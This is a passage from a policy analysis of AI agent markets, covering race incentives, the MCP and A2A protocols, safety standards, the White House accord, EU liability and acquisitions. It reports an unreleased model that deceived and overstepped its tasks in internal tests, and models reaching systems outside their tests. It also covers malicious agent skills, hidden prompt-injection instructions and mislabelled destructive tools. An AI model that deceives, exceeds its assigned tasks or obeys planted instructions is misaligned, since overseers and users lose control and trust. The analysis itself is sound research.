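OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through messaging apps. It spread rapidly in early 2026. Users can add "skills", which are packages of instructions and code published by other people. Staufer and colleagues cite a February report in the technology magazine The Decoder that attackers were spreading malware through skills. Researchers had found more than 300 such skills in OpenClaw's public library. The project responded by scanning skills for malware, which catches known malicious programs more reliably than harmful instructions written in plain language.

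The agent itself also had a serious flaw that could give an attacker control of a user's copy if the user clicked on a malicious link. The project released a fixed version on 30 January 2026, a few days before researchers published the details. But the fix protected only people who installed it, as with the patch Microsoft released two months before WannaCry.

A boom can make a product more dangerous through sudden popularity, even if its maker isn't trying to beat a rival. OpenClaw began as one programmer's project, with no investors or sales, and became popular before anyone had built a way to check what strangers added to it. Competition between firms is therefore a poor explanation for these failures.

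### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), which quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports that in internal tests the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking for further directions.

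The cancellation is clear evidence that a race doesn't always lead firms to release unsafe products. Gangwar writes that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value. OpenAI found the problem because it tested for deception, and a firm that didn't run such tests would have had no reason to cancel.

The cancellation may have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale earlier the same month. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Other companies may have held back models without anyone finding out, and others may have released models with similar faults, so although this case shows that restraint is possible, it doesn't show how common it is.

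### Can small firms afford to wait?

A two-month delay can take a much larger share of a start-up's income than of a large developer's, as an invented example shows. Suppose the developer's current model earns $1 billion a month and the next one would earn $1.1 billion. The delay costs the developer $200 million, about 9% of what it would have earned in that time. The start-up has $6 million in the bank, spends $500,000 a month and has nothing to sell except the delayed product. It earns nothing for two months and uses up two of the 12 months its money would last.

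The start-up might survive by raising more money, which is easy at the height of a boom. After a change like the one in China in the summer of 2026, investors may refuse. The firm then has the strongest reason to launch at once, and by Shavell's reasoning it also has less to lose from an accident. Pressure to release early could be greatest just after investors stop providing money.

However, richer companies weren't always more cautious. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered browser agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner placed on the riskier side, while the far smaller companies behind Brave and Firefox offered limited assistants with better protection. These smaller companies could limit their assistants because people already used their browsers for other reasons. A start-up that sells only an agent can't remove most of the agent's powers and still have a product. Similarly, in Gan's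 model, a lab races less when it has a valuable business to protect besides the prize it is racing for.

Small agent makers are also less able to correct a fault in the model itself. OpenAI can retrain a deceptive model or keep it off the market, but a start-up that buys access to the model can only add its own checks, limit the agent's permissions or switch suppliers. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different companies, which makes switching easier. But a firm has to detect the problem first, and thorough testing is a fixed cost that takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget.

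### Do the conditions for a race hold?

#### First-mover advantage

Evidence from China suggests that launching early brings little lasting advantage in general-purpose agents. Zhang reports that monthly visits to Manus fell from 28 million to 23 million, and visits to Genspark from 15 million to 11 million, while Tencent's newer WorkBuddy reached almost 21 million in June 2026. An analyst Zhang quotes thought that users of personal agents will switch as soon as they find a smarter and cheaper one. Tencent's existing customers probably helped it more than an early launch would have.

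A first-mover advantage could still develop. An agent that has data on a person's habits and access to their accounts is inconvenient to replace, and a business that has built its procedures around an agent may keep it for years. The advantage looks small for now, but firms may hurry because they expect a large one, as many did in the dot-com boom.

#### Shared underlying models

Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on three families of AI models, so a weakness in one family could affect many products. In Choi and colleagues' model, shared technology also adds to the pressure to release early.

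Agents that share a model are not equally safe, though. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Firefox with Claude as its assistant and found it the least risky of the seven browsers, but they warned users most strongly about Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside web pages. The access each maker gave the agent seems to have mattered more than which model it used. HashJack also affected some browsers and not others. The correlation between rival products is therefore probably well below 1, which weakens the pressure to release early.

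Shared models could also speed up improvements, since a developer that improves one model can make many agents more resistant to hidden instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a stronger incentive to make these improvements than the supplier in Tsoy's model, because they also sell agents under their own names.

#### Visible or hidden safety

Users can see at once whether an agent books the right hotel, but not whether it would obey a hidden instruction on the hotel's website. They can't learn much from the makers either, because more than half of the safety fields are empty. This is the problem Anderson compared to the market for used cars.

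Outside researchers expose some failures, and 18 of the 30 agents in the Index have a channel for reporting flaws or a programme that pays people who find them. The HashJack case only partly fits Arora, Forman and colleagues' finding that one firm's patch leads others to patch sooner. Perplexity finished its fix after Microsoft did, but Google made no change. Publicity is less effective when a maker can describe the behaviour as intended and customers can't judge for themselves.

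#### Fear of falling behind

Franziska Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing AI browsers "because they're under competitive pressure". Roesner studies these companies from outside, so this is an informed opinion, not evidence from their internal decisions. It is consistent with how similar the products are, since several rivals gave their agents access to logged-in accounts when nobody knew how to make that safe. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's game also tended to match their rivals. But customers may have wanted the same features from every browser, which would make the products similar even if the companies didn't fear their rivals.

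Start-ups have a further reason to hurry if they think a model developer will soon copy their product, because it may be worth little by the time extra months of testing are finished. In most race models, each firm hopes to win a lasting prize, but a start-up that expects to lose its market may release early just to earn some money first. Weakening first-mover advantages, as Choi and colleagues suggest, would do little to slow such a start-up down.

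OpenAI's cancellation shows that the fear has limits among the large developers. It also gave rivals some information about how far ahead OpenAI was. A company that learns of a competitor's delay can spend the extra time on its own tests or try to take the lead.

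## AI agents and interfaces: standards, failed products and acquisitions

The systems a misdirected agent can reach increasingly depend on shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers pass work to one another. Both are mainly compatibility standards, and firms adopted them quickly because their products benefited from the connections. Many of the security rules came later and are easier to ignore.

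### What the protocols do

The Model Context Protocol specification divides each connection among a host, a client and a server. When someone asks a chat app to move a meeting, for example, the app is the host, and a client inside it exchanges messages with a server, here the calendar company's program. The server lists its tools, such as finding or changing an event. The language model chooses one, and the client sends the request. If ten apps each had to connect to 50 services, they could need 500 separate connectors. A common protocol reduces that to 60 implementations, one for each app and service.

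In the A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A travel-booking agent could read a hotel chain's card and pass the booking to the hotel's agent. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that common protocols make it easier for businesses to change suppliers, since they don't have to rebuild every connection.

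MCP and A2A each began at a single company and now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the new foundation in December 2025 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to that foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

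The foundation had 247 member organisations by August 2026 (Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026)). A governing board sets its direction, and engineers from several companies maintain the protocols. McCaffrey, one of MCP's core maintainers, works at Microsoft. Netscape and Microsoft similarly handed web encryption to a neutral body. However, the companies that build the largest agents still have much influence over the rules of the agent protocols.

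### Security features at launch and later

When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched in 2024, it set out security mainly as principles for the companies that used it, such as the principle that users must understand and agree to all access to their data. The current specification keeps these principles but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

Later versions added more precise rules. The table draws on the protocol's lists of changes for March, June and November 2025, and on the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) for July 2026.

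| Version | Main security changes |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A common method for granting access to a server, and labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive |
| June 2025 | Protection against malicious servers obtaining access tokens, and a guide to good practice |
| November 2025 | A way to ask for extra permissions only when an agent needs them |
| July 2026 | Checks on who issued a permission, and a ban on reusing saved credentials with a different issuer |

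An access token is data that lets a program use an account without the password. The June 2025 change requires the client to specify which server a token is for, so a dishonest server can't collect a token and use it elsewhere.

The July 2026 check is meant to prevent a "mix-up" attack, in which a client that uses several issuers of permissions sends one issuer's secret code to another, dishonest issuer. The client can notice the switch if the reply names its issuer. The specification requires clients to check the issuer's name when the reply contains one, but only recommends that issuers include it. This is a little weaker than McCaffrey's account, which says the protocol now makes the check mandatory and closes off the whole class of attack.

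Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes rely on ideas that other online services had used for years. The internet standard for naming the issuer dates from 2022, two years before MCP. The delay therefore looks more like the "sell first, fix later" pattern of the dot-com years than a wait for better technology. MCP's designers may have had good reason to start simply, since nobody knew whether anyone would use it.

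Publishing a safer version of a protocol doesn't ensure that developers adopt it. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, cites a survey by Astrix Security in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, the access method added to the protocol in March 2025. The figure is second-hand, and some servers need no login because they offer only public information. According to Hyrax, OAuth became compulsory for servers on the web in November 2025, but IntuitionLabs describes authorisation as still optional.

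Some features look more protective than they are. A malicious server can label a destructive tool "read-only", so the specification says hosts should not rely on labels from untrusted servers. IntuitionLabs notes that "roots", which told a server which folders to work in, never stopped it from opening others. The July 2026 version of the specification began to phase out roots.

The larger gap is that a login check identifies the program making a request but not whose instructions it is following. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction still has valid credentials, so it passes every check. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* lists agent identity, checks on each request, delegation and audit records among the things MCP still leaves to its users. Tigera sells security software, so it gains from pointing out gaps, but the protocol's own text supports much of the list. The Coalition for Secure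 AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its own guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, in January 2026.

A2A's agent cards could specify from the start how a caller should prove its identity. When Google donated the protocol in June 2025, it still listed trustworthy identity, delegated authority and agent security as subjects for further standards. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, includes signed cards (Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*). A signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the publisher is careful or that the agent's work is accurate. An agent may still book a room based on a price that another agent invented.

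Firms can see compatibility errors immediately because a badly formatted message fails, but a server without a login still works and may be more convenient. The MCP project also tests the software kits that developers use to build connections, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that its Ruby kit passed every test of conformance to the specification. These tests cannot establish whether a user understood an app's consent screen.

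### Safety standards and their penalties

Several organisations have written safety standards for agents, but few can punish a firm that ignores them.

| Standard or scheme | Who has to follow it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | No penalty from NIST |
| OWASP list of agent risks | Nobody | No penalty |
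| AIUC-1 certificate | Companies that choose to buy it | The company can lose the certificate |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No penalty |

NIST, a government agency that develops technical standards, asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents and launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative the next month. The initiative supports research on agents' identity and security, as well as standards written by industry. NIST has also proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to use that catalogue, so the adapted controls could reach agent makers through government purchasing, as the first American car safety rules reached carmakers.

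The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first risk on the list is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which includes prompt injection. Others include the misuse of tools, false information planted in an agent's memory, and insecure messages between agents. Such a list can become more influential when a powerful customer adopts it. For example, early versions of the payment card standard required merchants to build websites according to secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. No group of buyers has yet set a similar requirement for agents on that scale.

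Certification and insurance could also supply the missing penalty. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. An outside auditor reviews the agent's safeguards, testers attack the agent at regular intervals, and a certified company can seek insurance against the agent's mistakes. Unlike New York's emissions stations, an insurer has a reason to want honest tests, because it has to pay for failures. But the agent maker still pays for the audit, and a start-up can sell its agent without a certificate or insurance.

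The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several established insurers, including WR Berkley, had instead asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Such exclusions would leave more small agent makers unable to pay court judgments against them. The requests also suggest that insurers don't yet know how to price the risk.

#### The White House accord

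On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

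- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The reference to break-ins followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models reached systems outside their tests. Agents that act through a browser or a company's files raise the same problem. However, the accord covers the companies behind the leading models. Start-ups that build agents on those models haven't promised anything, and neither have Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers.

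Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. Trump also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That would be hard because, as Gan points out, the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's restraint depends on seeing what its rival does.

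*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. Experts disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California, quoted in the article, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

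Gan's model gives some support to both opinions. Audits could reduce risk by making safety work more effective, but the labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34% of the reduction. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead. The model can't show how well the audits would work.

According to the accord's text, its steps may later become law. On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it until about mid-February 2027 to finish its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force first commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the study's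 three subjects is the control of models and accountability for them.

### When an AI device loses its maker

Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, began selling the AI Pin in April 2024. The device clipped to the user's clothing and cost $699, plus $24 a month. It answered questions, took photographs and made calls, but almost everything it did depended on Humane's servers. The Pin sold poorly, but Humane was still in business in October 2024, when it recalled about 10,500 charging cases because their batteries could catch fire.

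On 18 February 2025 HP announced a $116 million deal to buy Humane's software and patents and hire much of its staff. HP did not take over the Pin. Humane told customers that in ten days the device would stop making calls, answering questions and connecting to its servers, and that the company would then delete their data. They had until then to download their photographs and notes. Only customers whose Pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024 could get a refund.

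Deleting the data protected customers' privacy better than Toysmart's original plan to sell its customer list. The shutdown also removed a possible danger, since a Pin that can't connect to anything is of little use to an attacker. But customers were left with a useless device and perhaps lost some photographs.

Embodied, which made Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. It then worked on software that would let owners run the robot from their own computers. Children could keep using Moxie, but no company would be responsible for finding and fixing its security flaws.

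An acquisition can end a product less abruptly. Limitless made a pendant that recorded and summarised its wearer's conversations. When Meta bought the company in December 2025, Limitless stopped selling the pendant but promised existing customers at least another year of support and let them export or delete their recordings. Customers in the European Union and Britain lost the service much sooner, though. Users of OpenAI's Atlas browser fared better than Limitless customers because its agent features moved to another product.

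None of these companies sold its customers' data to the highest bidder, but three of the four had a rich owner or buyer with a reputation to protect. A start-up that closes without a buyer may have nobody left to answer a customer's request to delete their data.

### The EU's revised product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A small maker has the same liability as a large one and can't avoid it with a disclaimer in the contract.

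The law also gives injured people someone else to sue if the maker is outside the EU. Suppose an American start-up sells a wearable agent in France and then closes, and a fault in the device starts a fire. The owner can claim from the company that imported it or from the start-up's official representative in the EU. If there is neither, the owner can claim from the company that stored and shipped the device. A shop can be liable if it doesn't name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month.

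The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If a fault in the language model caused the harm, the owner might have a claim against the model's developer, which usually has far more money than the start-up that made the agent. This reduces the judgment-proof problem and gives importers and model developers a reason to ask how safe a start-up's product is. However, the owner would have to show that a defect in the model caused the harm, when the cause might instead be that the start-up gave a sound model too much access.

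A start-up that offers its agent only as a download may have no importer, warehouse or shop. If the start-up becomes insolvent and the model wasn't at fault, a victim may have nobody to sue. The directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent makers, but it requires neither these schemes nor insurance.

A maker can also be liable if it fails to supply a security update that would have kept the product safe. This rule matters for software that firms release early and plan to fix later, but it is less useful against a firm that no longer exists. A claim could still be based on a flaw the product had when it was sold. It is less clear who would pay for a danger that arises after updates stop.

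Claimants may find it easier to prove their case than under the old law. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. These rules help less if a bankrupt firm has deleted its records.

The largest gap is in the types of harm the directive covers, which are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover the price of the faulty product, so it would not have helped Humane's customers get their $699 back. It also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, so it usually wouldn't apply if an agent leaked a user's email or spent money on the wrong hotel, although other laws might. The directive is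 therefore likely to affect makers of physical devices more than makers of browser agents.

Free software developed outside any business is exempt, so a volunteer who publishes an agent doesn't become liable for what it does. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable.

### Acquisitions

Larger companies have bought makers of nearly every kind of AI interface.

| Announced | Buyer | Company or product | What happened |
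|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | HP | Humane | The AI Pin shut down |
| July 2025 | Cognition | Windsurf, a coding tool | The product continued |
| July 2025 | Amazon | Bee, a wearable recorder | The product continued |
| September 2025 | Atlassian | The Browser Company, maker of the Dia browser | The product continued |
| December 2025 | Meta | Limitless | New sales of the pendant stopped |
| 2026 | SpaceX | Cursor, a coding tool | SpaceX also owns the model developer xAI |

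A sale can separate a product from the people who know it best, which makes its flaws harder to fix. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion, partly for a licence to its technology. Three days later Cognition, another AI company, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product and most of the staff. Cognition kept the product going.

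Nobody appears to have measured whether security or disclosure changed after any of these purchases. A future edition of the AI Agent Index could partly answer this if it kept the same questions and compared how products changed after a sale with how similar products that stayed independent changed over the same period. How quickly a maker fixes reported flaws would be a better measure than the number reported, because a famous new owner attracts more people to look for flaws.

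An acquisition can affect customers' choice of model. In June 2025, when news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The sale fell through, but the incident shows that a small agent maker bought by a model developer may no longer be able to switch to a safer model.

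Companies that test agents are also being acquired. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for finding security flaws in AI systems. OpenAI could use these tools to improve its own agents, but its rivals may be less willing to rely on them.

### Is there a dominant design yet?

The signs of a dominant design are that most makers offer the same basic form, that this form has stayed stable for several years, and that makers of other forms are leaving. The connection between agents and tools comes closest to showing these signs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit many times, but no rival protocol for tools has comparable support.

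MCP isn't stable yet, though. The July 2026 version removed the opening exchange between client and server and the lasting sessions that followed, so each request now carries the information needed to process it. Developers had to change how their servers worked. The project has since promised to wait at least 12 months between marking a feature for removal and removing it, which should make later changes easier to test.

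Coding tools have also become similar. Most read a project's files, edit them, run commands and try again when a test fails. Makers still disagree about where the tool belongs, and sell it as a code editor, a command-line program or a service on remote computers. This shared design is too new for anyone to know whether it will last.

The design of browser agents is less settled. Some companies sell a browser built around an agent, as OpenAI did with Atlas, and others add an assistant to an existing browser. The products also still differ in how much the agent can access.

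Companies agree least on what form wearables should take, and have sold pins, pendants, wristbands and glasses. Glasses are ahead in sales. By February 2025, the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica had sold two million pairs of the Ray-Ban glasses it makes with Meta. Humane's failure removed only one pin from the market, which is too little to count as a shakeout.

The number of firms is also a poor guide for agents in general, because nobody has a reliable count of firms entering and leaving. Investors' retreat in China and the acquisitions in the table could be the start of a shakeout.

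### Would consolidation make agents safer?

The main arguments for consolidation are that a large owner can survive a delayed launch and compensate people it harms, and that an owner that develops the model can retrain it if it is faulty. Consolidation would also give the accord's signatories a larger share of the market.

The evidence on AI browsers weakens this case, since some of the riskiest designs came from the richest companies and some of the safest from much smaller ones. Common protocols can also provide part of the benefit without mergers, because when MCP's maintainers add a protection to the official software development kits, a two-person start-up can use it as easily as Google can.

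Shared protocols and models can also spread flaws. Stanley warns in *MCP security isn't inevitable* that thousands of servers copy the same patterns, so the same failure can appear in many organisations at once. If 10,000 companies build servers from a sample program that skips a login check, an attacker who learns to exploit one server can try the same attack on the others. Correcting the sample won't fix the copies already in use.

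Consolidation would add to this danger if it also reduced the number of models and interfaces. Customers who learned of a flaw would have fewer products to switch to, so the firms responsible would have less reason to fix it quickly, like the most dominant browser maker in Jo's data. The remaining companies would also have more influence over the protocols and the standards written under the accord, and could use that influence to keep careful start-ups out.

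A business that connects its tools through an open protocol can replace an unsafe agent without rebuilding everything, which gives agent makers a reason to protect their reputations. That incentive could weaken if a few companies come to own both the models and the interfaces. The protocol would still work, but businesses might have few other agents to switch to.
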